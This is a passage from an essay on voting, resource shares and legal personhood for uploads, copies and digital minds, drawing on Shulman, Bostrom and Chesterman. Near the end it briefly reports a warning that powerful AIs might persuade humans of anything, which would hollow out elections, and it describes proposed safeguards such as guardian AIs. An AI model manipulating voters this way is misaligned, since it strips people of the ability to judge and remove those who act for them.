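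If each copy of an upload could vote, an upload whose copies doubled every day would outnumber 100 million voters in 27 days. Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary democratic principles would then entitle digital minds to political control, including over taxes, welfare payments and property rights. Unenhanced people who had kept everything they owned might therefore lose it at the next election. With so many recipients, an equal basic income would also have to fall below what a human needs to live on.

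Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what rules we would accept if humans could duplicate themselves. We would probably amend the constitution to stop people from winning elections by copying themselves, for instance by making each person share one vote with their copies. We might also limit reproduction with permits, or require parents to set aside enough money for their offspring's needs before creating them.

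Sharing one vote would work well for a thousand copies of a person on the first day, when they would all have the same opinions, but badly after fifty years, when they would have different jobs, families and politics and still only a thousandth of a vote each. Giving copies more voting power as they grew apart might be fairer, but someone seeking power could make a million copies and wait for their voting power to grow.

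Limiting the number of copies seems better because everyone who existed could then have a full vote, but some people would break the limit. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might give illegally mass-produced copies less political power than similar minds, to reduce the incentive to make them. Each copy would remember deciding to commit the crime, which would weaken any complaint that the law was punishing it for what somebody else did.

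Another approach is to guarantee humans a share of resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. By the standard of total well-being, the split is almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. By ordinary human standards, it may be at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds could make the total resources so enormous. In the later paper, they see a plausible but weaker case for letting present humanity control something like 10%.

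Any such guarantee would make counting as human extremely valuable. If uploads counted individually, one of them could copy himself until he held most of humanity's share. If they didn't count at all, people would have to give up their inheritance to upload, and some would try to hide that they had uploaded. Counting each upload and all its copies as one human would avoid both problems, though the copies might object later for the same reason as the voters.

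### What the law recognizes now

Most legal systems recognize two kinds of person, as Chesterman (2026) explains in *From Slaves to Synths*. Natural persons have legal personality, meaning the ability to hold rights and duties, simply because they are human. Juridical persons, such as companies, have whatever rights and duties the law gives them. Someone with a brain implant is plainly a natural person, but an upload might be neither until a court or legislature decided its status.

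The laws and official proposals that Chesterman describes cover companies, temples, rivers, animals and AI, but not uploads or enhanced people. The closest is a 2017 European Parliament resolution that urged the European Commission to consider a legal status for robots, under which the most advanced might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman thinks most countries could grant AI legal personality but none should for now. A car maker could use it to shift the blame for a crash onto a car that owned nothing. He also sees no evidence that any AI is conscious, and he doesn't think sounding human is enough.

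The objection about blame is much weaker against uploads. An upload that had kept Dave's savings could pay damages and would have money to lose. When campaigners asked courts to free the chimpanzees Tommy and Kiko, the courts acknowledged the animals' intelligence but reasoned that rights presuppose duties. Uploads might meet that requirement, since they could pay taxes and obey court orders. It would still be uncertain whether they were conscious, and judges would be no better able than philosophers to settle the question.

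Chesterman suggests that lawmakers could explicitly limit legal personality to natural persons and their institutions. This option is meant to exclude AI, but a carelessly drafted rule could also take rights from people who began as human. If a court took "natural person" to mean a living human body, Dave would lose his house, his contracts and his right to sue when his last neuron was gone, or at some earlier point that a judge would have to choose. The rule should therefore specify what happens to people who change after acquiring their rights.

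Even full legal personality would not by itself give an upload a vote, since companies are legal persons and cannot vote. An entity also does not need legal personality to act on people's behalf. Chesterman notes that software already makes contracts for humans, under laws that treat it as their tool.

### A seat reserved for humans

Suppose a future constitution fills most of its council by open election but reserves one seat for a human. Whoever holds that seat can veto laws that would endanger people who have not enhanced themselves. The table shows how five claimants to the seat fare against four criteria.

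| Claimant | Human biology | Same person as someone born human | Shared human values | Descent from humanity, with its endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified human | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Person with implants | Mostly | Very probably | Depends on the implants | Yes |
| Gradually uploaded and enhanced person | No | Disputed | Uncertain | Descent yes, endorsement uncertain |
| One of a thousand copies of an upload | No | Disputed | At first | Descent yes, endorsement doubtful |
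| AI raised on human culture | No | No | Possibly | Cultural descent, endorsement needed |

The answers are clearest for biology, which is more relevant here than it is to moral status. A person with implants still eats, ages and catches flu, so a law that let factories poison the air would threaten her too. The uploaded person might remember asthma well, but polluted air could not harm her in that way because she would no longer have lungs.

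Whether the uploaded person is the same person as before depends on how we resolve the disputes about gradual replacement and on how much her upgrades changed her. If Parfit is right about division, each of the thousand copies has nearly everything worth having in survival, but they can't all be the one person who uploaded, and they can't all have the seat. Continuity is a better test for keeping one's own property than for speaking on behalf of others. A man who left his village at twenty is the same man at seventy, but he may know nothing about what the village needs.

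Shared values seem closer to what voters would want. Voters would probably worry more about an implant that altered a candidate's kindness than one that improved her memory. But an AI might do better than most humans on a test of values, and some unmodified humans would fail it. Whoever wrote and marked the test would also have more power than the winning candidate.

The last column is stricter than Nesov's definition, which counts anyone descended from humans and doesn't require approval. Unmodified people qualify by birth, and people with implants have never left the community that accepted them. The uploaded woman is harder to place because people may have approved of uploading without approving of her as their spokesperson. The copy is also hard to place, because people who welcomed one upload may never have agreed to a thousand. The AI can claim descent only through culture, so it would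 depend entirely on approval, and the constitution would have to specify whose approval counts.

No single criterion gives a satisfactory answer because the constitution combines two questions, who may elect the representative and who may serve. The seat exists to protect unenhanced people, so they should elect the representative, along with people whose implants have left them with the same bodily needs. Someone who uploaded would lose their vote for this seat but keep their vote for the rest of the council, like someone who moves to another district.

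The voters could then choose any of the five. They might well prefer the uploaded woman, for the same reason that a defendant who doesn't understand the law hires a lawyer who does. She would speak for them because they had elected her and could remove her. Her human past might help her win, but it wouldn't entitle her to the seat, and the AI needn't be disqualified for lacking a human past.

This arrangement has its own dangers. Bostrom and Shulman warn that powerful AIs might find humans easy to persuade, and so might a candidate who had matched them. An election would mean little if she could talk voters into anything. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting people's exposure to extreme persuasion and giving them guardian AIs to check what they hear. Voters would need that protection between elections too, or they might never notice a reason to remove her.

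The electorate might also shrink. If all but twelve people uploaded, those twelve would hold a veto over the laws of billions. The English borough of Old Sarum had similarly outsized power, sending two members to Parliament until 1832 though almost nobody lived there. The constitution could narrow the veto as the electorate shrank, but each remaining voter would still need as much protection as before. By then, they might be better off with rights that any one of them could enforce in court.
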